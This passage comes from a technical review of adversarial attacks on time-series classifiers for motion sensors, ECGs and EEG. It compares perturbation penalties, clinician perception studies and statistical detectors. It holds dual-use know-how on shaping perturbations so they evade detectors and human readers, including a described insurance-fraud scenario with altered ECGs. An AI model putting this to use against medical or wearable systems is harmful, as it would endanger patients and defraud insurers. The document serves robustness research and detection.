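in every channel, where x′ is the altered window and each feature has its own ε. To search for such a window, they turn the limits into a penalty that adds up the differences in the features, and give it the same weight as the classification loss. The features are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness (how lopsided the spread of readings is) or kurtosis (how much of the spread comes from extreme readings). The root mean square is nearly redundant here, because its square equals the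 squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

None of these features depends on the order of the readings. B contains the same eight values as the original toy signal, so its penalty is zero. A keeps the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, but raises the mean by 1 and the root mean square from 0.71 to 1.41. B therefore has the lower penalty here, while A has the lower penalty under the fused lasso. An attacker could even shuffle all the readings in a walking window with no penalty, although the result would look like static.

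Belkhouja and Doppa's initial list of nine features included one that depends on order: autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. They kept the features whose penalties converged well in a test on part of one dataset, and autocorrelation was not in the final set. This procedure selects features whose penalties the attacker can easily satisfy, and these may well differ from the features that would reveal a perturbation.

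TSA-STAT also replaces x + δ with a polynomial in the readings, such as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each reading. For a single window, this allows no new signals, because any altered window equals the original plus some δ. The polynomial is more useful in a universal attack, where one set of coefficients has to work on many windows, because it lets the change depend on the signal. In tests of universal attacks, polynomials of degree 1 and 2 worked better than a fixed δ, and higher degrees helped little more.

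Two of the nine datasets, WISDM and HAPT (Human Activities and Postural Transitions), come from motion sensors. WISDM has six classes and three channels, and HAPT has twelve classes and six channels. On both, TSA-STAT produced the chosen wrong label at least 70% of the time in most settings, including settings where the attacked classifier had trained on FGSM, PGD or C&W examples. Perturbations that Belkhouja and Doppa designed on a convolutional network also succeeded against two recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, at rates of 37% and 43% on HAPT and 50% and 41% on WISDM, but below 6% on a dataset of handwritten characters.

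Belkhouja and Doppa judge similarity using two-dimensional maps that place similar series close together. On these maps, TSA-STAT examples usually lie nearer to their originals than PGD examples. The main experiments include no detector or human viewers. A detector that used only the features the attack preserves would be useless against it. A classifier that used only those features would also be hard to fool, so a defender could run one beside the neural network and look for disagreements. Belkhouja and Doppa also derive a guarantee for classifiers from the same features.

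### Dynamic time warping

People rarely repeat a movement with exactly the same timing. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series while allowing for this, by stretching or compressing time locally before it measures the difference. For series x and z of length T, it fills in a grid of costs:

C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

Here d is the difference between two readings, squared in the examples below. Each cell adds d for reading i of one series and reading j of the other to the smallest total of any route leading to that cell. The last cell, C(T, T), holds the DTW distance. A route through the grid is called an alignment path, and it can pair one reading with several consecutive readings in the other series.

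For B, the path pairs the two pulses with each other and the flat stretches with each other, so the DTW distance is 0. For A, warping cannot reduce the distance. The original contains only 0 and 2, and A contains only 1 and 3, so every possible pair differs by at least 1. A path needs at least eight pairs, so the distance is 8.

| | A: every reading raised by 1 | B: pulse delayed by one reading |
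| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| L-infinity norm | 1 | 2 |
| Fused-lasso penalty | 0 | 8 |
| DTW distance | 8 | 0 |
| Change in mean | 1 | 0 |

The two perturbations have the same L2 norm, but the smoother one has the larger warping distance. An attack can therefore do well on the measure it was designed for and poorly on another, so a low score on one measure does not show that a perturbation is inconspicuous in general.

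Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, use the warping distance in an attack called DTW-AR. They prove that a DTW limit allows every perturbation that a squared L2 limit of the same value allows, as well as others. B is an example of the extra perturbations. The DTW limit allows everything the L2 limit does because pairing each reading with its exact counterpart is one possible path, and the total along that path is the squared L2 norm. The DTW distance is the smallest total over all paths, so it can't be larger. They conclude that DTW suits time series better, but the theorem by itself shows only that the DTW limit is looser. Doubling an L2 limit would also allow more perturbations, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the extra ones look natural.

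Computing DTW exactly takes time proportional to T², and an attack would have to repeat it at every step. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this by picking a random alignment path and keeping it fixed. The penalty is then

α₁ · (distance along the random path) − α₂ · (distance along the diagonal path)

The DTW distance is the smallest distance along any alignment path, so it can't exceed the distance along the random path, and a small first term ensures a small DTW distance. The second term subtracts the distance along the diagonal path, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance. This favors perturbed signals that are farther from the original in Euclidean distance, which leads the attack to perturbations that an L2 attack would miss. Both terms had a weight of 0.5 in the attack experiments.

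Alignment paths near two corners of the grid pair a few readings of one series with a great many of the other. These paths had to be excluded because they produced signals that no longer resembled the original. A small warping distance therefore did not ensure resemblance.

With white-box access, DTW-AR made the classifier assign every target label to every series in the five datasets in the main text, which include AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy and Heartbeat. Different random paths usually led to different perturbations of the same series. Belkhouja and colleagues counted two results as the same if their L2 distance was below 0.1, and by that measure between 87% and 93% were unique. That variety makes it hard for a defender to learn a fixed pattern. The main experiments test the attack against classifiers, including retrained ones, but not against a perturbation detector.

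A penalty should tolerate changes in timing only where timing doesn't define the class. Cardiologists read the intervals between the waves of an ECG, so warping an ECG can change the correct diagnosis as well as the classifier's. In motion data, the warping has to affect all the sensors together. Belkhouja and colleagues compared a version of dynamic time warping (DTW) that shifts every channel in step with one that lets each channel shift separately, and saw no major difference in the attack's effectiveness. But separate shifts could make the attack much easier to detect, because if it delays the accelerometer and not the gyroscope, the two no longer describe the same rotation.

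### Closeness to the original class

The penalties so far compare an altered window with its own original, which a defender never has. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, compare it with whole classes instead. If the true class is i and the classifier's wrong answer is j, their camouflage coefficient is

(‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

Here m is the average of all series in a class, and d is their average distance from m. Dividing by d corrects for some classes being more spread out than others. Suppose x′ lies 3 units from the centre of its true class and 5 from the centre of the wrong one, and both classes have an average distance of 2. The coefficient is (3/2) / (5/2) = 0.6. Lower values are better for the attacker. When the coefficient is above 1, the altered series is closer to the wrong class relative to each class's spread, so the classifier's answer is no longer surprising,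 and Wang and colleagues count this as a kind of failure.

The original x does not appear in the formula, so an altered series could differ greatly from its original and still score well if it moved towards the centre of its class. A series identical to that centre would score 0, the best possible score.

The class centre is a poor reference for wearable data. Series in the UCR archive are mostly aligned, so their average looks like a typical member of the class, but activity recognition systems cut windows at arbitrary points in a stride. Averaging many such windows of walking cancels the peaks of some against the troughs of others, so the centre is close to a flat line. A signal would then get a low coefficient for looking like no movement at all.

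TSFool, the attack built on this measure, targets recurrent networks, whose gradients are hard to compute. It starts from a genuine series that the classifier misclassifies even though the series closely resembles others of its class. It then takes the most similar series that the classifier classifies correctly, moves it towards the misclassified one until the label is about to change, and adds a little random noise to cross the boundary. Most of δ is therefore the difference between two genuine signals of the same class, which helps it look natural.

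Wang and colleagues tested TSFool on ten UCR datasets and one dataset with two channels. They also ran four standard anomaly detectors, which look for unusual data without training on examples of attacks. Averages over the ten UCR datasets were as follows, with size given relative to the range of the data:

| Attack | Success rate | Size | Camouflage coefficient | F1, one-class SVM | F1, isolation forest | F1, local outlier factor | F1, recurrent network |
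| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| C&W | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 3.86% | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

HopSkipJump is a black-box attack. TSFool was the hardest attack to detect with three of the four detectors, but C&W was slightly harder with the fourth, the local outlier factor. The ranking is more informative than the F1 values, which also depend on how rare the perturbed inputs were.

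The success rates are not fully comparable, because TSFool attacks only the series it selects, while the other attacks were run on all of them. On the series TSFool selected, C&W's success rate rose to 81.15%. An extended version of TSFool that attacks every series succeeded 83.93% of the time. Its perturbations averaged 10.71%, more than twice as large as the original version's, yet its coefficient improved to 0.78. On the PPOC dataset, by contrast, TSFool's perturbations averaged 2.40% but its coefficient was 1.13, which is a failure by Wang and colleagues' definition.

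Sixty-five volunteers also judged plots of heartbeats from the ECG200 dataset. In one task, each volunteer saw seven TSFool examples and judged whether each fitted better with its true class or with the wrong one. The true class won on five of the seven and received 57% of all votes. In the other task, volunteers compared TSFool and PGD versions of the same heartbeat, and 87% of votes favoured TSFool as the better fit to the true class. Such evidence from human viewers is rare, but the volunteers were asked which class a signal fitted, not whether anyone had tampered with it.

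### Do norm limits suit images but not time series?

Several of these studies start from the claim that Lp norms work for images but fail for time series. One argument for this is that changes with the same norm can be easier to see in a time series. Wang and colleagues changed one pixel in a photograph and one reading in an ECG, each with an L-infinity norm of 37.72%. The changed reading is obvious, while the changed pixel is hard to notice. They call this a toy case, and it is evidence against L-infinity more than against norms in general. An L2 norm relative to the signal would have shown the difference, because the photograph has many more values than the ECG.

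Belkhouja and Doppa argue instead that a perturbation within a normal limit can change the true class. In a dataset of chlorine measurements, some series of different classes lie within an L2 distance of 0.3, about the average size of an FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.3. On HAPT, C&W changed several signals by 1.5 or more in L-infinity norm, while many signals from different activities differ by less than that. Belkhouja and colleagues add that WISDM has series of different classes within an L2 distance of 2, whereas FGSM and PGD need an ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series.

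These distances show that a perturbation could turn one activity into another, but whether it does also depends on its direction. FGSM follows the classifier's gradient, which may not point towards real examples of another activity. Showing that images differ in this respect would also require measuring the same distances between photographs.

Pialla and colleagues checked the true class more directly, on about 20 UCR datasets. They gave each series the label of its nearest neighbour by warping distance, before and after the attack. On most datasets the label usually stayed the same. On each of three others, including one of electrical signals from eye movements, the perturbed series all got the same label. This check is rough because a nearest-neighbour rule can make mistakes, but it suggests that perturbations can change the true class on a minority of datasets. They also checked by eye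 on a dataset of digits written in the air, where SGM fooled the classifier on 82.9% of the samples. The perturbed digits they plotted still looked like the originals.

The detector results suggest that perturbations are easy to detect largely because the limits on their size are loose. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD and C&W had almost the same camouflage coefficient, but PGD's perturbations were more than four times as large, and the detectors' F1 scores were two to seven times as high for PGD. In the tests by Pialla and colleagues, C&W came within about one percentage point of SGM without any smoothness term. Factors other than size also matter, since HopSkipJump made the smallest perturbations in the table and was still easier to detect than C&W with three of the four detectors. To avoid these detectors, an attacker gains most by first making the perturbation small, and can then gain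 a little more by shaping it.

Sokerin and colleagues also consider L2 and L-infinity limits insufficient for time series, and use a trained detector as the penalty.

### Limits in attacks on forecasting models

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) applies similar limits to forecasting, where the attacker wants a wrong prediction of future values instead of a wrong label. It tests foundation models, which are large models trained on many kinds of series so that they can forecast new ones. Each attack has a hard limit on the share of time steps it changes and another on the size of each change. By default, it alters the last steps before the forecast begins, because the models are more sensitive there. With a share of 10% and a window of 500 readings, the first 450 would stay untouched, so a defender could compare the later readings with them.

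The limit on each change is ε times the variance of the input. This is meant to treat series on different scales comparably, but variance grows with the square of the scale. If a defender records the same movement in units ten times smaller, the readings become ten times larger and the permitted change becomes a hundred times larger. A limit proportional to the standard deviation would avoid this. The two limits are the same for series already scaled to a standard deviation of one.

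*Fre-CW* (2025) attacks forecasts with a frequency-domain loss and observes that most earlier designs come from image research. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes another way to limit the number of changes. The attacker computes a perturbation for the whole input, masks each time step in turn to measure its importance, and keeps the changes only at the most important steps. The same paper notes that existing attacks on forecasting perturb each input independently, as if the inputs were unrelated.

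That independence could be a serious weakness against wearable systems, whose windows usually overlap. In Kurniawan's setup, for example, a 500-step window starts every 50 steps, so most readings belong to ten windows. An attacker who perturbs each window separately would give the same reading up to ten different values. A defender with access to the windows could find the mismatch by subtracting one window from another where they overlap, however small or smooth each perturbation is. An attacker who alters the recording before the system cuts it into windows avoids the mismatch, but then has to find one perturbation that works in all ten windows.

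## Can clinicians see the perturbation in an ECG?

Clinicians read ECGs by eye, so researchers can test whether a person notices a perturbation. Two studies did this with single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to recognise irregular heart rhythms. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested two clinicians, and its preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, gives the detailed results. *ECGadv* tested three cardiologists and 57 members of the public.

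Asking clinicians whether an altered trace still shows the same heart rhythm is different from asking them whether someone has altered the trace. A cardiologist can recognise a normal rhythm through obvious electrical interference, so a correct diagnosis does not mean that the trace looked clean.

### How the attackers smoothed the perturbation

Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the challenge. The network labels each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to stroke), another rhythm, or noise. For the ordinary attack they used PGD with steps of 1 and a limit of 10, in the units of the recording. If PGD shifts a reading in the same direction ten times, the shift reaches the limit and stays there, and neighbouring readings often shift together. The perturbation therefore contains implausible square waves, with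 flat stretches at +10 and −10 and jumps of up to 20 between them.

To remove the edges, Han and colleagues replaced each entry of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, and the method averages the results from five curves with widths from 5 to 19 readings. This turns a jump of 20 into a gradual rise whose steepest step is about 3.3. At 300 readings a second, the whole rise takes about 63 milliseconds.

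Smoothing a finished perturbation might also remove the part that causes the misclassification, so Han and colleagues included the smoothing in the search. At each of 40 further steps, they calculated how changing the unsmoothed values would affect the network's output after smoothing. The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly.

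The attack in *ECGadv* has the same form as C&W but a different penalty. With the usual squared L2 norm, it left rows of small peaks, which the researchers describe as almost impossible in a heart rhythm. They replaced the norm with

var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

which is the variance of the differences between neighbouring entries of the perturbation. It is high for a jagged perturbation and zero for a straight line. *ECGadv* mentions only level lines here, but a sloping line also scores zero. The researchers kept the mean of the altered trace at zero and its variance at one, which leaves little room for either. They had also considered dynamic time warping, because earlier perception studies found that it ranks the similarity of curves more as people do. But a version that suits gradient descent took 12.28 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness penalty. With that penalty, the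 attack produced the chosen wrong label 99.9% of the time.

### Does the trace still show the same rhythm?

Han and colleagues asked a medical specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical system whether the two ECGs in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. Each pair contained an original recording and its smoothly perturbed version. On average, the clinicians said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. The other 1.4% may include ordinary mistakes, since clinicians also misread unaltered recordings.

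The three cardiologists in the *ECGadv* study named the rhythm in 48 shuffled traces. Twelve were originals (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with another rhythm). The other 36 were altered versions of those twelve, made with the L2 penalty, the smoothness penalty or both. One cardiologist misread one original, but all 108 judgements of altered traces matched the original rhythm. Such alterations could still change about 3% of cardiologists' judgements, and possibly more, because the altered traces came from only twelve recordings.

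Both groups of researchers attribute the result to what clinicians look at. Han and colleagues say people rely on coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave (the small bump before each spike), which small perturbations barely change. The *ECGadv* researchers suggest most of their perturbations fell in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists judged the intervals between peaks.

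These tests establish that the network made an error, but not that the perturbation was hard to see. Without them, one could argue that the perturbation had really turned a normal rhythm into an abnormal one and that the network was right to change its answer. In the *ECGadv* test, the traces made with the L2 penalty, which have implausible peaks, scored 100%, as did the smooth ones, so the test cannot measure how easy a perturbation is to see.

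*ECGadv* set out to test whether the perturbations aroused suspicion and concluded that they did not. But it also reports that the cardiologists thought the subtle perturbations might be instrument noise, which suggests that the cardiologists noticed some of them. Noise is a familiar problem in ECG work, and Venton and colleagues note that it affects the detection of abnormalities by both clinicians and software. An attacker may therefore not need an invisible perturbation if clinicians would attribute a visible one to noise.

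### Can a reader pick out the altered trace?

Han and colleagues tested this by showing the same two clinicians 100 pairs of an original ECG and its PGD version, then 100 pairs of an original and its smooth version. The clinicians had to pick the altered trace in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right for 95% of the PGD pairs but only 62% of the smooth pairs. The heart specialist scored 65% on the smooth pairs and the other clinician 59%.

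Smoothing made the perturbation much harder to spot, but the clinicians still did better than chance. They got 124 of 200 pairs right (62%), and two people guessing on 100 pairs each would do at least that well less than once in a thousand attempts. In its abstract, the published paper *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* calls the smooth examples "invisible to human expert evaluation". That is too strong given the clinicians' score, though "hard to see" would be fair.

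The order of the tests may have affected the clinicians' score on the smooth pairs. They judged the PGD pairs first, so they may have kept looking for square edges, which the smooth pairs didn't have. Practice on smooth examples, with feedback, might have raised their score.

In a clinic, a reader usually has a single trace and no untouched copy to compare it with. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, gives a rough idea of how much harder this is. Suppose each trace gives the reader an impression of oddness, which varies from trace to trace along a bell curve, and altered traces seem odder by d standard deviations on average. The reader of a pair picks the odder trace and is right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 95% then gives a d of about 2.3, and 62% gives about 0.43. From d, we can estimate how a reader would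 do with single traces:

| | PGD | Smooth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs judged correctly (measured) | 95% | 62% |
| Single traces judged correctly (estimated) | 88% | 59% |
| Altered traces flagged if the reader also flags 10% of clean ones (estimated) | 85% | 20% |

These estimates are probably optimistic. Both traces in a pair come from the same patient, so differences between patients cancel out. Someone reading a single trace has to distinguish a perturbation from an unusual feature of that patient's ECG.

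In a third task in the *ECGadv* study, members of the public saw an original ECG with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each set, giving 9,000 judgements in all. The majority chose the version made with the smoothness penalty over the one made with the L2 penalty in 81% of sets. They also chose smoothness alone over a mixture of the two penalties, though only in 60% of sets. The L2 attack's perturbations were presumably smaller by the L2 norm, which it minimises, but people still found the results less similar to the original. This supports the *ECGadv* view of what people notice over that of Gu and colleagues, who expected rapid oscillation to pass as noise. However, the task did not test whether either version would pass as unaltered.

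Judgements of similarity also vary from trace to trace. In the heartbeat test by Wang and colleagues, 55 of the 65 volunteers chose the true class for one perturbed example, but only 13 did for another. The attack's examples on this dataset had an average camouflage coefficient of 0.63, which would place a typical example well inside its true class. Even with an average like this, individual examples can look wrong to most people.

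Feedback from clinicians can make synthetic ECG images harder to tell from real ones. In three rounds of testing, healthcare professionals tried to distinguish images in *GenECG*, a synthetic dataset, from real ECG images. They were right 63.9% of the time in the first round and 59.8% in the second. The researchers used their comments to improve the images, and accuracy in the third round was 53.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.6% to 58.1%, which includes chance. The images showed ordinary recordings, not adversarial examples, but an attacker could refine a perturbation in the same way with a clinician's help.

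### Claims that go beyond the reader tests

Later work often treats attacks on ECGs as generally invisible. *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram*, a review, describes adversarial changes as typically imperceptible to the human eye, although the clinicians identified 95% of the PGD examples. A Medical Xpress news report, *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), describes the noise as too small for humans to make out, but the 1.4% it reports for the clinicians comes from the diagnosis test. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) plots one example of each attack and describes the PGD trace as unnatural and the smooth one as difficult to distinguish from a real ECG. This agrees with the clinicians' scores, but it is the researchers'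 own impression.

The clinicians' scores apply to smooth perturbations that Han and colleagues limited to 10 units. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) tests defences against the same attack with limits as high as 100. If the units are the same, those perturbations can be ten times as high as the ones the clinicians saw. They may be a good test of a classifier, but we can't tell from the clinicians' score of 62% whether a person would miss them.

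The sampling rate also matters, because the smoothing width is set in readings, not milliseconds. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, keep the original widths for two datasets, one with 125 readings a second and the other with 500. The widest curve, at 19 readings, lasts 152 milliseconds in the first and 38 in the second, compared with 63 in the recordings that the clinicians judged. The bumps are therefore slower in the first dataset and sharper in the second than those the clinicians saw, and either change could make them easier or harder to see.

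The cardiologists and the public judged only attacks that edit a stored recording, where the attacker can keep the change as small as possible. *ECGadv* also simulates an attack on a live recording, in which the attacker does not know exactly when the recording starts and the device filters out some frequencies. To work despite these obstacles, and on other patients' recordings, the perturbation has a minimum size as well as a maximum. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), an attack with off-the-shelf hardware made an arrhythmia classifier give a wrong answer, which shows that a physical attack is feasible.

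### Who looks at the signal?

A clinician can catch a visible perturbation only by looking at the ECG. People still read ECGs on a large scale. For *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025), 167 certified technicians labelled 14,606 recordings beat by beat. The average recording lasted 14 days, or about 40,000 strips of 30 seconds. The study tested software that would report directly to physicians, without the technicians. If hospitals adopt such software, fewer people will examine the full recording, and a short perturbation is more likely to go unseen.

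The clinician who reads an ECG may also be the attacker. *ECGadv* describes a cardiologist who alters patients' recordings to get false claims past an insurer's software. If the cardiologist submitted another patient's ECG instead, the insurer could catch the swap by comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings, because heartbeats are distinctive. A small perturbation leaves those distinctive features largely intact. Wiedeman and Wang argue that even an honest clinician may struggle, because the correct diagnosis is often ambiguous.

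Human inspection matters much less for accelerometers. All the reader tests described here used ECGs, and their results do not carry over to motion data. A cardiologist knows what a P wave should look like and can recognise a shape that a heart would not produce, but an accelerometer trace has no such standard shape, since it changes with the activity, the wearer and the way the device sits on the body. There is also far too much motion data to read. Kurniawan's setup starts a new 23-channel window every second, which makes 86,400 windows a day.

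People can check the classifier's answer more easily than the signal. Someone who has just walked home knows that "sitting" is wrong, but a patient usually can't tell whether a watch has misjudged their heart rhythm. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the signal was perturbed, because classifiers make mistakes on untouched data too. And the check only works if someone sees the answer while they still remember what the wearer was doing.

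Sokerin and colleagues say that a central difficulty in attacking time series is hiding the perturbation from both people and detection programs. Their measure of success, concealability, is one minus the F1 score of a trained detector, so it doesn't test whether people notice the perturbation. For motion data, testing with a program is more relevant than testing with people, because a program can examine every window and a person will see almost none.

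## Which statistical tests expose perturbed signals, and when do they fail?

A program that checks every window has to reduce each one to a few numbers and compare them with those from genuine windows. The mean and standard deviation are poor choices because shuffling the readings doesn't change them. Measures of regularity depend on the order of the readings, and they usually change when small jumps interrupt a smooth curve.

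*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for FGSM and BIM attacks. The detector computes two measures of regularity for each series, sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis, and compares them with a model of clean data, so it can be trained without examples of attacks.

### Sample entropy

Sample entropy measures how often stretches of a signal that match go on matching one reading later. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, give the formula as

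SE = −ln(A / B)

B is the number of pairs of w-reading stretches in which every reading differs from its counterpart by less than a tolerance r. A is the same count for stretches of w + 1 readings.

Take w = 2, r = 0.1 and the series 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. Then change the fifth value from 1 to 1.4:

| Start | Clean, two readings | Clean, three readings | Changed, two readings | Changed, three readings |
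| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1.4 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1.4 | 2, 1.4, 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.4, 2 | 1.4, 2, 1 |
| 6 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |

In the clean series, the two-reading stretches that start at positions 1, 3 and 5 match one another, as do those that start at 2, 4 and 6, giving six matching pairs. All six pairs still match when the stretches are extended to three readings, so the entropy is −ln(6/6) = 0. In the changed series, only two pairs match at two readings (1 with 3, and 2 with 6), and only 2 with 6 still matches at three, so the entropy is −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

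The table leaves out the two-reading stretch at start 7 because no third reading follows it. A program that includes this stretch counts nine matching pairs in the clean series instead of six, and returns an entropy of 0.41. Entropy values from two programs are therefore comparable only if both count stretches the same way.

The tolerance is usually a fifth of the series' standard deviation, which is exactly 0.1 for the clean series above. This means that rescaling a recording, such as by changing its units, doesn't change the measure. Adding a constant to every reading doesn't change it either.

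### Detrended fluctuation analysis

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) measures how far a signal's running total strays from a series of straight lines:

1. Subtract the mean from every reading and replace the series with its running total.
2. Cut the running total into segments of w readings.
3. Fit a straight line to each segment by least squares.
4. Take the root mean square of the distances between the running total and the lines. The result is the fluctuation, F(w).

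For the clean series above, F(4) is 0.224. Changing the fifth value to 1.4 leaves F(4) at 0.224, although the same change raised sample entropy from 0 to 0.69. The fifth value is the first in the second segment, so changing it raises the running total throughout that segment, and the fitted line rises with it. Adding 0.4 to the sixth value instead would raise F(4) to 0.257. One measure can therefore miss a change that the other detects, which is a good reason to use both and to calculate F for several segment lengths.

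### A model of clean data

The last part of the 2020 detector is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the measurements of clean series and flags any series that falls outside it. The detector reached 97% accuracy in the best case. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, a 2023 paper by Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, reports that the SVM had a contamination setting of 0.1. This setting treats about a tenth of the clean training series as outliers, so the false-positive rate on new clean data should be near 10%.

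The 2023 paper reports that the older detector produced degenerate features on 13 of the 85 UCR datasets. One possible cause is sample entropy, because if no stretches match at w + 1 readings, A is zero and the logarithm has no finite value. Short or irregular series are the most likely to have no matches.

The entropy of clean wearable signals also varies with activity. Walking is repetitive, so its entropy is low. When someone lies still, the sensor records little but its own noise, and the tolerance shrinks along with the signal, so the entropy can be as high as for pure noise, about 2.2. Suppose an attacker randomly adds 0.1 to some readings in the still window and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, and the sensor noise is far smaller than 0.1. The window then contains two levels, and any two readings match about half the time, so the window becomes more regular and its entropy falls to about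 0.7. A model that covers both activities may accept 0.7 as normal because it lies between their values.

### Recurrence plots

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's own detector starts from the difference between every reading and every other reading:

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

A recurrence plot of T readings is a T-by-T grid of the absolute differences between every pair of readings, which a program can process as a greyscale image. The series 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 gives a checkerboard of zeros and ones. If the fifth reading changes to 1.4, every cell in the fifth row and fifth column becomes 0.4 or 0.6, except the one where they cross, so one altered reading changes 14 of the 64 cells.

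The detector then makes two more versions of the image using two standard image-processing operations, opening and closing. Opening removes bright details smaller than a chosen neighbourhood, and closing fills in small dark ones. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar use opening to suppress the traces of a perturbation and closing to amplify them, and they expect both to leave a clean plot almost unchanged. For each of the three images, the detector subtracts the local average from every cell, divides by the local contrast, and fits a two-parameter bell-shaped curve to the results. The six parameters go into a one-class SVM with the same settings as in 2020.

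For the main test, they used all 85 datasets and the perturbed copies that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had made with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1. They tested on three mixtures: half clean and half FGSM, half clean and half BIM, and equal parts of clean, FGSM and BIM. A detector that flags everything is right two thirds of the time on the third mixture but only half the time on the other two, so accuracies on the third aren't comparable with the rest. They also generated PGD attacks and a momentum variant of BIM, both with smaller steps, and averaged the results over five runs.

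The new detector ranked significantly above the 2020 detector and random guessing in every comparison. Ranks don't show the size of the lead, however, because a detector that wins by one percentage point on every dataset gets the same rank as one that wins by thirty. The new detector worked on all 85 datasets, including the 13 where the 2020 detector had failed. Several simpler descriptions of image texture, applied to the same plots, were also competitive with the 2020 detector, and one beat it. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the plots.

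Speed depends on the length of the series because the grid grows with the square of that length. A 500-reading window gives 250,000 cells per channel. The new detector computed its features 3.65 times as fast as the older one on average, but only 0.62 times as fast on the longest series, which had 2,709 readings.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also checked whether ordinary noise resembles an attack. They added random noise with the same energy as the perturbations, one hundredth of the signal's, and plotted the features of clean, noisy and perturbed series from two datasets in two dimensions. The noisy series formed a separate group. The researchers conclude that the method can distinguish noise from attacks, but the one-class SVM flags anything outside the clean group without separating the two, and on these maps the noisy series fall outside it. Unless the training data include similar noise,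 the detector could flag the effects of a loose strap as an attack.

### Correlation between EEG channels

For signals with several channels, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar suggest computing the six parameters for each channel and joining them into one list. This list describes each channel separately and omits how the channels vary together. That is a particular weakness for EEG, because neighbouring electrodes on the scalp pick up much of the same activity.

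*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes itself as the first study of detecting adversarial attacks on brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn EEG into commands for a device. *Enhancing Adversarial Attack Detection in EEG Signals With Covariance Entropy* proposes covariance entropy, an uncertainty measure that accounts for the variance and correlation between channels.

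A simpler quantity shows why correlation can help. For normally distributed signals, the entropy of several channels together equals a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, which holds each channel's variance and each pair's covariance. Take two channels with a variance of 1 and add a perturbation with a variance of 0.01 to each:

| Correlation of the clean channels | Perturbation | Rise in entropy |
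| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | independent in each channel | 0.205 |
| 0.98 | identical in both channels | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | independent in each channel | 0.013 |

Independent changes to the channels stand out when the clean channels are nearly identical, because genuine signals almost never make them differ. If the attacker changes both channels together, the rise is about a fortieth as large. Like the laws that link ECG leads, the test restricts an attacker who controls every channel but doesn't stop them.

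The covariance entropy paper applies its measure to both noise and adversarial attacks and concludes that it is valuable for detecting contamination, which is a weaker claim than detecting attacks. A loose electrode also weakens the correlation between channels, so distinguishing it from a tampered recording requires further evidence.

### How well do the measures work across datasets?

Kim and colleagues tested the 2020 measures more broadly. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network on each UCR dataset, attacked each network with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1, and computed sample entropy and fluctuation at widths of 3, 5, 7 and 9 readings. They then trained an SVM to separate clean from perturbed series. Unlike the 2020 one-class model, the SVM learned from examples of both, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown attack would lack.

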